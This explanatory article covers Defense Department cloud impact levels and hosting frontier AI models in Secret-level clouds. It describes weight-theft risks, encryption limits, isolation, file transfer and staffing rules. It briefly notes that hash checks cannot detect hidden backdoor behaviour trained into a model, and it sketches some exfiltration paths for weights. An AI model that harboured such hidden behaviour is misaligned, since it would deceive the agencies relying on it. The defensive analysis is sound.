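# Defense Department Cloud Impact Levels and the Classified Hosting of Frontier AI Models

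## Classified information, government clouds and model weights

The US Defense Department (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) assigns impact levels to the cloud computing services it uses. Each level limits how sensitive the government information in a service may be, from impact level 2 (IL2), mostly for public information, to IL6, for information classified Secret. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the part of the department that assesses cloud services, sets the rules for the companies that sell them. The intelligence agencies have their own clouds for information classified above Secret, which the guide does not cover.

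Since 2024 several AI companies have placed frontier models, the most capable models of their time, in these government clouds. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in the national security enterprise, a presidential memorandum directs the national security agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. This practice has led to the argument that if the government already runs frontier models in facilities built to keep secrets from foreign spies, those facilities may be a template for keeping the models themselves out of foreign hands.

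### How the government sorts its information

US law and policy divide government information by the consequences of its disclosure. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels, each tied to a degree of damage to national security that an official must be able to identify or describe. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a large middle category below these levels, covering information that is sensitive but not classified. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run separate networks for these different kinds of information.

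| Category | What puts information there | Main network |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | No classification and no special handling rule | NIPRNet |
| Controlled unclassified (CUI) | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits safeguards | NIPRNet |
| Confidential | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage | SIPRNet |
| Secret | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage | SIPRNet |
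| Top Secret | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage | JWICS |
| Compartmented | The information touches intelligence sources, methods or analysis, and each reader needs separate approval | JWICS |

A compartment is an extra restriction on information that already has a classification level. A Top Secret clearance establishes that the government trusts a person in general, and admission to a compartment lets that person see one particular body of intelligence. Compartmented information is not a fourth level above Top Secret, although people often speak of it that way, and the order allows no other terms for classified information unless a statute provides them. Staff read compartmented material in a SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose.

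NIPRNet, the unclassified network, reaches the public internet through gateways the department controls. SIPRNet carries traffic up to Secret and also links to the Secret networks of other federal agencies. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret and compartmented traffic. Even an analyst cleared for all three has to use each one separately, and moving a file between them requires an approved transfer process. "Putting a model on SIPRNet" therefore means installing a copy on machines that SIPRNet users can reach, because a connection to the developer's ordinary commercial service would break the network's isolation.

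The label "national security system" applies across categories in the table. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on cyber threats describes such a system as one that processes classified information or supports military and intelligence missions. An unclassified system can therefore fall under stricter rules than an ordinary federal computer. A memorandum of June 12, 2026 rescinds earlier cybersecurity directives and formally makes the National Security Agency (NSA) the national manager for the security of these systems, according to the law firm Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The memorandum also re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, which the White House expects to set baseline requirements and issue binding directives. DISA based its 2025 cloud guide on the committee's older instructions, so some of the details may well change.

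### Renting a cloud, and who takes part

A cloud provider owns a large pool of computers and rents out shares of it over a network. DISA follows the standard division into three kinds of service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processors, storage and network connections and installs everything else. Platform as a service adds an operating system and programming tools, so the customer brings only its own application. Software as a service provides a finished application that the customer can configure. The categories overlap, since some platforms offer little more than bare infrastructure and others are nearly complete applications.

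The choice among the three kinds of service affects how much security work the customer must do. Ron Rice, of DISA's cyber standards branch, described cloud security as a shared responsibility in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (CC SRG)* (2018). A customer who rents infrastructure has to secure whatever it builds there, while one who rents finished software has less to do but still has some responsibility. DISA fits every product into one of the three kinds, whatever the vendor calls it, and has no separate category for a language model that programs call over a network.

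Cloud services can also be layered. DISA gives the example of one company's software running on a second company's infrastructure in a third company's data center, and applies the guide to all three. A frontier model can enter a government cloud this way, with an AI developer supplying the software and a large cloud company supplying the infrastructure.

Five parties recur in what follows:

- DISA assesses a cloud service and grants it a provisional authorization, a finding that this particular service may host defense information at a given impact level.
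- The cloud provider, for instance Amazon or Microsoft, offers the service.
- The mission owner is the Defense Department body that puts its system or data in the cloud; Rice stresses that it is the provider's customer and not the end user, so the mission owner is the command that arranged for the service, while the officer typing a question is the user.
- The model developer, for instance OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the model and normally owns it.
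- An integrator, for instance Palantir, combines other firms' services into one product and, when it holds the main contract, answers to the department for the compliance of everything underneath.

Model developers are new to this system. The key terms listed at the start of DISA's guide include several kinds of cloud provider and the mission owner, but not a company whose main contribution is a trained model. A developer that sells the department a finished service counts as a cloud provider, while one whose model runs inside another company's product is more like a subcontractor. The same model weights can therefore be hosted in the same data center under quite different terms.

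### Model weights and what a thief gains

A trained language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. In a study of weight theft, the research organization RAND (2024) puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of processor-years and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train.

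The weights are a set of files that hold the results of all that spending, data and engineering. Someone who copies them can skip every step that produced them. According to RAND, the thief would then need only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

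A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it. Nothing comparable exists for weights. The copy performs exactly as well as the original, the developer cannot recall it or switch it off, and the thief can run it without the filters and monitoring that the developer applies to its own customers. That is why security writers treat a copied file as a complete loss. It has already happened on a small scale: RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. (Models whose developers publish the weights on purpose fall outside the whole problem, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.)

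The commercial loss from a stolen model shrinks with time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. If that pace held, a rival could match a two-year-old stolen model with about an eighth of the original computing power, so the theft would have saved it much less. The stolen model's capabilities, including any harmful ones, stay the same.

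Model weights are in some ways easier to guard than an AI company's other secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast them with algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few secured servers. They are also large, so limiting a network's outgoing bandwidth can slow their theft. Sending one terabyte takes about thirteen minutes at ten gigabits per second but about three months at one megabit per second, which gives the defender more time to notice. A bandwidth cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive. The two kinds of secret are also not fully separate, because a thief who studies stolen weights can recover some of the techniques used to make them.

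### Why encryption does not settle the matter

An encrypted file is useless without its key. Encryption therefore protects a model's weights in storage and on their way from the developer to a data center, but not while the model is in use.

To produce a word, a model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. In each layer, the processor multiplies a list by a table of weights and does some further arithmetic before passing the result to the next layer. The processor needs the true values of the weights, because multiplying by the encrypted values produces noise. The machine must therefore decrypt the weights and hold them in memory, usually spread over several chips, for as long as the model is answering questions. Methods exist for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

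Confidential computing limits which people and programs can read the decrypted weights. It uses features of the chip to isolate a program's working memory from the rest of the machine, including from the administrators who run it. RAND lists it among the measures for the second-highest of its five security levels, with the qualification "when available". The weights are still decrypted inside the protected area, so their safety depends on the chip and its manufacturer.

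Encryption keys, like model weights, have to be readable while in use. DISA's guide requires the cloud provider to let only the necessary process access an unencrypted key, to keep the key in memory no longer than necessary, and to delete it securely afterwards. A key can be needed for only a fraction of a second, whereas the weights of a model in daily use are needed in memory for months.

### The government's data and the developer's weights

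Running a frontier model in a classified cloud puts sensitive government data and the developer's valuable weights on the same machines, which someone other than the developer runs. The government's data consists of the documents users give the model, their questions, and the answers.

The rules are meant to protect the department's data. DISA requires cloud providers to accept that the department owns the information its users place or create in the cloud, unless a contract says otherwise, and forbids providers to mine it for their own purposes. Mission systems must be able to encrypt stored data under keys that only the department controls. DISA says this guards against outside hackers and against cloud provider employees who might look at data they shouldn't see. Controlling the keys also lets the department make its data permanently unreadable when it leaves a provider, without that provider's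 help.

Some of this protection applies to anything stored in the facility. A guarded building, cleared staff and a network with no path to the internet make both war plans and model weights harder to steal. To that extent, classified hosting could serve as a template for protecting weights. Other parts carry over badly. Encryption keys that only the department controls keep the cloud provider out of the department's files. If the same arrangement covers the weights, the developer has no key to its own model and must rely on its host's care and the terms of the contract.

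Under the Obama administration's order, officials may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. CUI similarly excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and did not get from the executive branch. The weights on a developer's own servers would therefore normally be neither classified nor CUI, however dangerous the model, even though the order covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The status of a copy inside a government cloud is less clear, because someone could argue that the government now controls it. The status of a copy that an agency has trained further on Secret documents is even less clear.

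A mission owner picks the impact level based on the sensitivity of its own information, not the value of the model. The same weights could in principle serve one office that handles public documents at IL2 and another that handles Secret documents at IL6, while the developer also runs them in its commercial service. A classified cloud can at best protect the copy inside it, but a thief needs only one copy and will prefer the least protected. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers can gain access to weights.

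It is unclear whether rules the government made to protect its own data would protect even that copy of a developer's weights from a state attacker, meaning an intelligence service or military unit. Such an attacker can combine hacking with recruited insiders, tampered hardware and physical access.

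## What the impact levels cover

DISA defines each impact level by how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable. The levels matter for model weights because they determine which security rules apply to the machines running the model. The table lists the four levels from DISA's cloud provider guide of January 30, 2025.

| Level | Information allowed | Who may share the cloud | Connection | Control baseline |
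|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, plus some nonpublic information that is neither CUI nor data for military operations | Anyone the provider sells to, including the public | The internet | FedRAMP Moderate |
| IL4 | CUI and other nonpublic mission data, including data that directly supports military operations | US federal, state, local and tribal governments, companies that support them, and in some cases other companies | NIPRNet for most of the department; other customers arrange their own private or internet links | FedRAMP Moderate, plus CNSSI 1253 controls at MMx |
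| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection than IL4 gives, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them, or the department alone | As for IL4 | FedRAMP High, plus CNSSI 1253 controls at HHx; more controls for national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors running Secret systems for the department, or the department alone | Private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits | FedRAMP High, plus CNSSI 1253 controls at HHx, the extra controls for national security systems and the classified overlay |

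DISA describes the harm from disclosure as "limited" at IL2 and "serious" at all three higher levels. IL4, IL5 and IL6 therefore differ mainly in the kind of information they hold. IL6 is for classified information, and IL5 is the minimum for a national security system. IL5 also covers CUI for which the information's owner, a statute or a regulation requires extra protection. The official who categorizes the information decides whether it qualifies, so two offices with similar records could reasonably end up at different levels.

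The connection column also reflects a change in who monitors the network. At IL2, the department relies on the protections that the provider gives all its customers, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025). From IL4 upward, the department extends its own network boundary to the provider and monitors the connection.

### Reading the control baselines

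A security control is a single safeguard, such as a limit on failed logins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogs these controls in Special Publication 800-53. A baseline is the set of controls from that catalog that a system must implement. FedRAMP, the government-wide program for assessing cloud services, has Low, Moderate and High baselines. DISA starts from the Moderate or High baseline so that it can reuse assessments other agencies have already accepted. It then adds controls and tightens some settings, an approach it calls FedRAMP+.

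One setting, for example, limits failed logins. From IL4 upward, DISA allows administrators three failed attempts, after which another administrator has to unlock the account. Ordinary users get ten attempts if the system limits how fast they can try, and the account unlocks automatically after thirty minutes.

CNSSI 1253 is an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems that tells agencies which controls a system needs. An agency first rates the system on three qualities:

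- confidentiality, meaning that only authorized people can read the information
- integrity, meaning that nobody can alter it without authorization
- availability, meaning that users can reach it when they need it

Each rating is low, moderate or high. The shorthand lists confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability, with an x where no rating is fixed. MMx means moderate confidentiality and integrity, and HHx means high confidentiality and integrity, both with no fixed rating for availability.

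DISA checks availability only against the FedRAMP baseline, and a service can receive a provisional authorization whatever the result. An IL6 authorization is therefore poor evidence that a service will stay up, though it is good evidence of strong secrecy controls. A mission owner who needs a service to keep running through a crisis must put that requirement in the contract.

An overlay adds or changes controls for a particular kind of information or system. The classified overlay applies to every IL6 service, while other overlays depend on the data. For example, DISA notes that some types of CUI need a further privacy assessment before they can go into an IL4 service. IL5 has two sets of controls, one for CUI and a longer one for national security systems, so a buyer with a national security system needs to know which set the assessors used.

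The phrase "FedRAMP IL5" mixes up two schemes. DISA calls this usage inaccurate, because impact levels belong only to the Defense Department and the FedRAMP baselines do not address national security systems or classified information. An IL5 service needs a FedRAMP High authorization, but that authorization alone is not enough for IL5.

### Why there is no IL1 or IL3

DISA's first rules for commercial clouds, the Cloud Security Model, had six levels. Version 1 set out the framework and gave guidance for public data, and version 2.1 added CUI. In January 2015, DISA replaced the model with the *Department of Defense (DoD) Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* and reduced the six levels to four. It merged level 1, for public information, into level 2, and level 3, for low-impact CUI, into level 4. The remaining levels kept their numbers for consistency with the earlier model, according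 to the passage quoted in FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The contents page of the 2015 guide still has headings for levels 1 and 3.

The gaps in the numbering have no meaning today and don't indicate how much changes from one level to the next. The biggest practical change is probably between IL5 and IL6, because IL6 covers classified information, which the provider must host on separate, dedicated infrastructure.

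Mark Orndorff, then DISA's risk management executive, told the department in 2015 to expect quarterly updates, FedScoop reported, but releases came much less often. The second came out in March 2016, and DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016) lists many administrative corrections in it. The third, DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2017), followed a year later, and the fourth took almost five more years. Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* (2022), a law firm's client alert, describes the fourth release as narrowing the differences between FedRAMP and Defense Department requirements.

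In June 2024 DISA split the guide into one document for cloud providers and another for mission owners, as ExecutiveGov (2024) reported. DISA also moved the requirements to Revision 5 of the NIST catalog. The provider guide covers what a company must do to sell a cloud service to the department. The mission owner guide covers how to choose a service, configure it and secure whatever the mission owner builds on it.

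In its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the detailed rules that accompany the mission owner guide, DISA gave existing IL5 and national security systems until June 2026 to adopt Revision 5, two years after the new guide's first release. Their owners also had to submit a plan for moving to the High baseline, which suggests that some of these systems had been running on a lower one. An IL5 authorization from before the split may therefore rest on weaker controls than the table shows.

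DISA issued a third release of these detailed rules on August 13, 2025, and had apparently not replaced it by June 2026. One change extends a firewall rule to IL2 customers that have dedicated infrastructure connected to the department's network. The rule requires customers renting infrastructure or a platform to restrict network ports and filter traffic to and from that network. The January release had exempted IL2.

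The provider guide may also have a newer release. Corsec (2025), a security certification firm, listed "Cloud Computing SRG" among DISA's updates in a September newsletter but did not specify which of the documents had changed. DISA's web page, *DoD Cloud Computing Security*, describes a single guide, which the agency plans to update quickly when necessary. Anyone who relies on a particular requirement should check the release date as well as the title.

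### IL7 and the limit at Secret

The mission owner guide, like the provider guide, covers classifications only up to Secret. For anything higher, DISA refers mission owners to the office of the department's chief information officer.

Journalists and some procurement officials call clouds above Secret "IL7," but DISA has not defined such a level. The two guides do not describe the information an IL7 cloud may hold, set rules for who may share one, or provide a control baseline for assessing one. Security requirements for clouds above Secret come from other authorities.

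A claim that a model is available at IL5 or IL6 refers to published definitions and to the department's catalog of authorized services. If a company announces that its model is available "at IL7", a reader would have to ask which agency accredited the system and for what classification.

### Choosing a level in four cases

To choose a level, the mission owner rates its system under CNSSI 1253 and picks the level that best fits that rating and the sensitivity of the information. It may choose a higher level than necessary, although DISA recommends a service that matches the actual risk. In its detailed rules, DISA assigns medium severity to hosting public information on a service that lacks the right authorization. It assigns high severity to hosting CUI, unclassified national security information or classified information on an unlisted service. High severity covers weaknesses that, if exploited,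 lead directly and immediately to a loss.

A base that wants to publish its visiting hours, maps and job notices on a public website can use IL2, because all of that information is cleared for public release. It can choose any service with a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization. Confidentiality hardly matters, but integrity does, since an intruder could post a false closure notice. A contact form that collects names and email addresses needs a privacy officer's approval, which DISA requires for low-sensitivity personal information at IL2. Drafts can be more of a problem than the finished site, because a web contractor may not create or store CUI in an IL2 environment, even if the department plans to publish a cleaned-up version later.

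**Logistics records.** A supply command keeps unclassified records of fuel and spare parts deliveries, some of which may carry no CUI marking. Even the unmarked records normally go in IL4, because DISA excludes mission data for military operations from IL2 whether or not it is CUI. The command would move to IL5 if the owner of the records decided they needed stronger protection. If altered records could cause very serious harm, such as a unit running out of fuel, the command has to add specific requirements to its contract or use a Defense Department facility that meets the high baseline.

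Logistics records can also become more sensitive in combination. The Obama administration's order on classified information lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that qualifies for classification. For example, a month of deliveries to forty bases could show where the department is preparing an operation, even though deliveries to one base may reveal little. A language model that can search all the records makes such patterns easier to find, so the command should rate the whole collection as well as the individual entries.

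**An unclassified national security system.** A headquarters uses a command-and-control tool to assign aircraft to relief flights. The tool holds no classified information, and many entries are as harmless as a departure time. It still has to run at IL5 or higher because it supports the command of military forces, which makes it a national security system. The system's function sets this minimum, even when individual entries aren't sensitive. The rule doesn't apply to the logistics records because US law generally excludes routine business applications, including logistics, from the definition of a national security system.

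A Secret operations plan belongs at IL6, as would a Confidential one, because Confidential information has no separate level. The planners may keep unclassified supporting documents in the same service. If one annex is Top Secret, the guide does not cover it, and the planners have to keep it in a system approved for Top Secret information. The rest of the plan can stay at IL6 only if it does not reveal what is in the annex.

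A chat assistant is harder to place than any of these because its users decide what to put into it. The mission owner has to choose a level that covers the most sensitive material it will permit them to enter. An IL2 assistant is unsuitable for an office that works with CUI all day, even with a warning against pasting CUI in, because staff under time pressure will probably do it anyway and the office will then have to clean up a data spill.

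### Trying to grade a model's weights

A mission owner cannot tell from DISA's definitions which impact level a model's weights need if the developer trained the model without government data, keeps the weights secret and offers the model to the department.

At IL2, the weights would have to count as nonpublic information whose disclosure does limited harm. DISA considers harm to "organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals", and stealing the weights could do limited or very serious harm depending on whose losses the mission owner counts. A department that rents the model loses little directly, since its own service still works. The developer could lose much of the value of an expensive training run. If the thief uses the model for cyberattacks, the victims may have no connection to the department or the developer.

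IL4 would fit if the weights were CUI. The copy on the developer's own servers normally is not, but the case is stronger for the copy in a government cloud. CUI covers information that the government possesses and that some law, regulation or policy allows it to safeguard, and agencies treat some of the proprietary business information they receive from companies as CUI. However, a developer might deliver its files only to the cloud provider, which makes it doubtful that the government possesses them. Even if the copy in the government cloud did qualify as CUI, the marking would cover only that copy.

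At IL5 and IL6, the level depends on the system the model works in or the documents it reads. Replacing the model with a much weaker or more dangerous one would not change the level. The exception is a model that an agency has trained further on Secret documents. An official could have a reason to treat the new weights as Secret, but only because they may contain traces of the government's information.

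If the CNSSI 1253 ratings were applied without the definitions, as if the weights belonged to the government, the weights would be rated HHx, the pattern for both IL5 and IL6. Confidentiality would be high because nobody can undo the copying of a capable model. Integrity would also be high because someone who tampered with the weights could make the model give bad advice in ways that are hard to detect. Availability might be moderate because the developer can supply a fresh copy. The two levels differ in classification, and the weights have none. The scale also stops at high, so a model that could help its users build weapons would get the same rating as one whose theft would mainly cost its developer money.

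It is more practical to set requirements for weights by contract. DISA lets a mission owner add controls beyond the baseline to its contract with the cloud provider and decide how strict they should be. The mission owner could, for example, require a cap on outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the model. However, it has little reason to pay for more protection than its own data needs, and the developer, which does have a reason, may not be a party to the contract.

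## How a Secret-level cloud is isolated

An IL6 cloud runs on much the same technology as a commercial one. DISA expects it to be an exact or near copy of the provider's commercial cloud, so most of the extra protection comes from what surrounds it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has authorizations at IL2 for its ordinary US regions (groups of data centers run as a unit), at IL4 and IL5 for GovCloud, its government cloud, and at IL6 for its Secret Region. Moving a system from GovCloud to the Secret Region puts it on different machines.

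### Who shares the machines

Cloud providers normally put several customers on one physical server. A program called a hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and stops each customer from reading the others' memory. This is called logical separation. With physical separation, customers use different servers, storage and network equipment.

Logical separation depends on software, and DISA lists ways it can fail. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the provider's management systems, or an administrator might use broad privileges to look inside a customer's machine. Sharing a disk also creates a legal risk, since investigators who seize another customer's storage could get the department's data too.

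At IL4, logical separation is enough even between the Defense Department and commercial customers, as long as the provider can show that the separation is strong and monitors for attempts to get around it. At IL5, the provider must physically separate federal customers from everyone else, including state and local governments. Logical separation is still enough between federal customers, so the Army and the State Department could have virtual machines on the same IL5 server. IL6 also requires only logical separation between federal customers.

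DISA's text is not entirely consistent about IL5. A general passage in the January 2025 guide allows logical separation from outside infrastructure at IL2, IL4 and IL5, but the specific IL5 rules require physical separation from nonfederal customers. Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview*, which summarizes an earlier edition, also gives the stricter rule. DISA said in 2025 that it was reviewing the IL5 rules with the NSA.

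IL6 differs more clearly in requiring the provider to dedicate the entire infrastructure, including the systems it uses to run the cloud, to federal customers. DISA's separation rules also cover physical space at IL6. They do not at lower levels, so a provider could keep its IL5 servers in the same hall as its commercial ones.

This means that the public cannot rent virtual machines on the hardware that holds a developer's model weights. An attacker would have to come in through a federal customer, a contractor or the provider itself. But another agency's software may run on the same hardware, and if that agency's system is badly secured, the hypervisor has to keep an attacker who breaches it from reaching the weights. A mission owner that wants a dedicated server would have to require one in the contract.

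### What the cloud access point protects

DISA treats user traffic and management traffic as separate "planes" of a network. The user plane carries users' questions to an application and returns its answers. Administrators use the management plane to start and stop machines, change settings and install software. An attacker who controls the management plane can often do more damage than one who controls a user's account.

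A commercial cloud at IL5 usually connects to several networks. The department reaches it over a private line from NIPRNet, while the provider's other customers may come in over the internet. Its management plane may link to the provider's corporate network, which has its own internet connections and may extend worldwide. DISA requires the provider to show that nobody can use the cloud as a back door from the internet into NIPRNet. An IL5 service must also keep working for NIPRNet users if the department disconnects NIPRNet from the internet.

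A cloud access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring devices, sits between NIPRNet and the cloud. The firewalls let users on the department's network send requests to the cloud and receive replies, but block traffic that starts in the cloud unless someone has specifically authorized it. Other devices look for malware, intrusions and signs that a firewall has failed.

The cloud access point mainly protects the department's network from the cloud. DISA states that it "does not protect the cloud-based application" or the part of the network where the application runs. A mission owner who rents infrastructure has to build the defenses for both. If the mission owner uses finished software instead, the provider has to supply them.

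The firewall allows replies to requests from inside the department's network, so an intruder who had taken over a computer there could steal model weights if they found a way to request the model file from the cloud. Monitoring might catch such a large transfer, but DISA's basic list of access point functions does not include a cap on how much data a reply may contain. The application's own access controls, or a bandwidth limit that someone had chosen to add, would have to stop the theft.

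### The closed enclave at IL6

DISA requires an IL6 cloud to be a closed, self-contained Secret enclave that holds only the cloud's processing, storage and management. An enclave is a section of a network with its own boundary and a common set of security rules. The provider cannot manage the enclave from the corporate network it uses to manage its commercial services. Administrators use a dedicated Secret management network and log in with the same kind of hardware token as other SIPRNet users. DISA also requires a hardware token at IL5, but it was not enforcing the department's strictest token standard for the provider's own administrators.

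The enclave is closed except for a few controlled connections across its boundary. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* quotes a version of the rule that says the enclave is "connected only to SIPRNet". The matching passage in the January 2025 guide lacks those words, and other approved circuits are possible. An internal access point guards the connection to SIPRNet. Like the one at IL5, it protects the network, so the hosted application still needs its own defenses.

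Users reach a Secret-level cloud over SIPRNet, the Secret network, although people often describe such a cloud as "air-gapped." For example, a planner at a military base might use a SIPRNet terminal to send a question to a language model in a commercial provider's Secret region several states away. The question crosses government equipment on the base and then probably a commercial carrier's fiber, because DISA lets the Secret network extend over commercial lines beyond government boundaries. Strong encryption protects it on the way. At the data center, it passes through the access point to the model, and the answer returns by the same route.

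A private connection links the base to the data center, where the cloud region is a closed enclave. The region is not air-gapped in the strict sense, because that would require having no network link to the outside at all. The planner would then have to travel to a terminal inside the facility or have someone carry the question in on a disk.

| Term | Meaning | Commercial cloud at IL5 | Cloud at IL6 |
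|---|---|---|---|
| Private connection | Traffic avoids the public internet, though it may use a commercial carrier's lines | Yes, to NIPRNet | Yes, to SIPRNet or over another approved circuit |
| Closed enclave | Processing, storage and management all sit inside one controlled boundary | Usually no | Yes |
| Air gap | No network link to any outside system | No | No, although ordinary internet users cannot reach it |

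Some Secret traffic does cross the public internet. DISA mentions executives who use travel kits to connect to SIPRNet over the internet through strong encryption and approved gateways. Someone tapping the line would see only encrypted data unless they also broke into the gateway, the encryption equipment or the traveler's computer. That is much harder than attacking a public website, but it doesn't require crossing an air gap. SIPRNet also connects many other sites and agencies, so an intruder who reached any of them would already be on a network that leads to the cloud.

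### Getting files in and out

A closed enclave needs regular software updates from outside. Security patches and new model versions nearly always come from less protected networks, and a provider has to keep transferring them if it wants its Secret cloud to closely match its commercial one.

DISA's cloud guide requires an official to approve any transfer from a higher-level cloud to a lower one and someone to monitor the link for unauthorized traffic, but it gives little detail about the method of transfer. If classified systems are involved, the mission owner may need a cross-domain solution, a device that connects networks of different classifications and passes only the data its rules permit.

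The simplest route into an enclave is by hand. A typical transfer goes roughly like this:

1. Staff download the file on an unclassified machine and check the supplier's digital signature, which shows who released the file and whether anyone has changed it since.
2. They scan it for malware, often with more than one scanner, on a computer kept for the purpose.
3. An authorized person copies it to a disc or drive, records the transfer and carries it to the classified side.
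4. Staff there scan it again and compare its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, with the original before installing it.

A cross-domain device automates much of this. It may accept only certain file types, take each file apart, discard anything that breaks the rules and rebuild the rest on the other side. Some setups include a data diode, which sends data in only one direction. For example, an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other physically cannot carry a reply.

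The main danger in moving files up to the Secret side is that they may bring in malicious code. When files move down, the main danger is that they may carry secrets out, so someone has to review them for release, and a reviewer can miss a secret hidden in an innocent-looking document.

Model weights are hard to inspect. Some file formats for weights can also contain program code, which staff can avoid by requiring a format that holds only numbers. A matching hash shows that the model is the one the developer sent, but neither a hash nor a malware scan can detect hidden behavior caused by the developer's training or an attacker's interference with it. That check has to happen before the transfer or through separate testing of the model.

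The size of the weights is more helpful for security when someone tries to copy them out of the cloud. A cross-domain device set up to pass short messages is poorly suited to moving a terabyte of data, and the attempt should be easy to notice. Staff who bring in a model on a writable drive also need rules for handling the drive afterwards, because someone could use it to carry a different file out.

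Software updates can also undermine the isolation. DISA's assessment of a cloud does not cover the software needed to operate or configure it, so that software has to go through the department's normal approval process. If an attacker tampers with an update at the supplier and the approvers don't notice, authorized staff will carry the malicious code into the enclave. The code might have trouble sending data out, but it could still damage the system or help an insider.

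### Buildings

At IL5, a data center must meet the physical controls in the FedRAMP High baseline and a few that DISA adds. These are requirements for a well-run commercial facility, and an outside assessor checks them along with the rest of the service.

An IL6 cloud has to be in a facility approved for classified processing at Secret or above, but it does not need to be in a SCIF. On a military base, the facility has to be a secure room approved for open storage, where staff can leave Secret material out, or on running machines, instead of locking it in a safe.

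A Secret-level cloud in a company's own data center is subject to the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for protecting classified information that it shares with contractors. The program's rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants the facility clearance. A company cannot apply for one just to attract customers, because the process starts with a contract that requires access to classified information. DISA therefore considers it impossible for a newcomer to hold an IL6 authorization before it wins a contract, unless it already has the cloud in a cleared building for another customer.

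DISA also lets the department treat part of a commercial data center as if it were on a military base. The provider must dedicate the equipment to the department and put it in a separate room, a cage or at least locked cabinets with non-removable sides. An electronic entry system must identify each person by a token or biometric check and log when they come and go. The building's owner watches the space from outside with cameras and an intrusion alarm. DISA "highly" recommends, but does not require, that the department run its own motion sensors and cameras inside. Classified equipment may need further protection.

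These measures make it hard for outsiders to reach the servers, but people with a legitimate reason to be there can still touch the hardware.

### Staff

The government uses numbered tiers for background investigations, with Tier 5 the most thorough. DISA sets the minimum tier according to the impact level and what a worker can reach. These were the minimums in January 2025:

| Worker at the cloud provider | IL5 | IL6 |
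|---|---|---|
| Administrator without access to customer data | Tier 2 | No separate category |
| Administrator with access to customer data | Tier 4 | Tier 3 with a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 if misconduct could have government-wide or worldwide effects |
| Administrator with temporary or narrowly limited privileges | Tier 2, under a Tier 4 supervisor | Tier 3, under a Tier 5 supervisor |
| Cleaner or maintenance worker without electronic access | Tier 2 or an escort | Tier 3 or an escort |
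| Citizenship for system access | US citizen, US national or other "US person", such as a permanent resident | US citizen |

An IL6 provider must also have at least five employees who have passed a Tier 5 investigation, a deep background check. DISA's stated reason is that the company needs people who can attend higher-level meetings with the government. The requirement applies to the company as a whole and doesn't set how many of these employees must be on duty at any time. If the cloud shares a space where unescorted visitors need a Tier 5 investigation, the cloud's staff need one too.

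The supervised-administrator row describes a common safeguard against insiders. An engineer has no permanent privileges on the system and receives only those a task needs, for as long as it takes, while someone with a higher-tier background investigation oversees the work. This reduces what one dishonest employee can do alone, but only if the supervisor understands what the engineer is typing.

The escort in the January 2025 table physically accompanies a worker who has no electronic access. "Digital escorts" supervise engineers who work on a system remotely, and Microsoft used them to oversee engineers in China. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports that the department changed its rules after ProPublica exposed that arrangement. Only people "from non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems,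 and anyone escorting a foreign worker must have the technical skill to follow the work. ProPublica dates the change to September 2025 and reports that a later law effectively codified the ban on China-based staff. The new wording openly allows for escorted foreign workers, whom the January text seemed to exclude by barring foreign persons from IL4 and IL5 systems altogether.

*DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an August blog post by the security vendor InfusionPoints, describes a newer, seventh release of the provider guide that revises the facility provisions and updates the personnel requirements for IL4, IL5 and IL6. A provider preparing for an assessment now should not rely on the January 2025 tiers.

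The rules for staff also apply to subcontractors, including maintenance contractors who could see customer information or affect the cloud's security. An AI developer's engineer would probably need US citizenship and a clearance to repair a model at IL6. If the developer had no such engineer, it would have to guide the provider's staff through the repair without seeing the system.

### Keys for stored data

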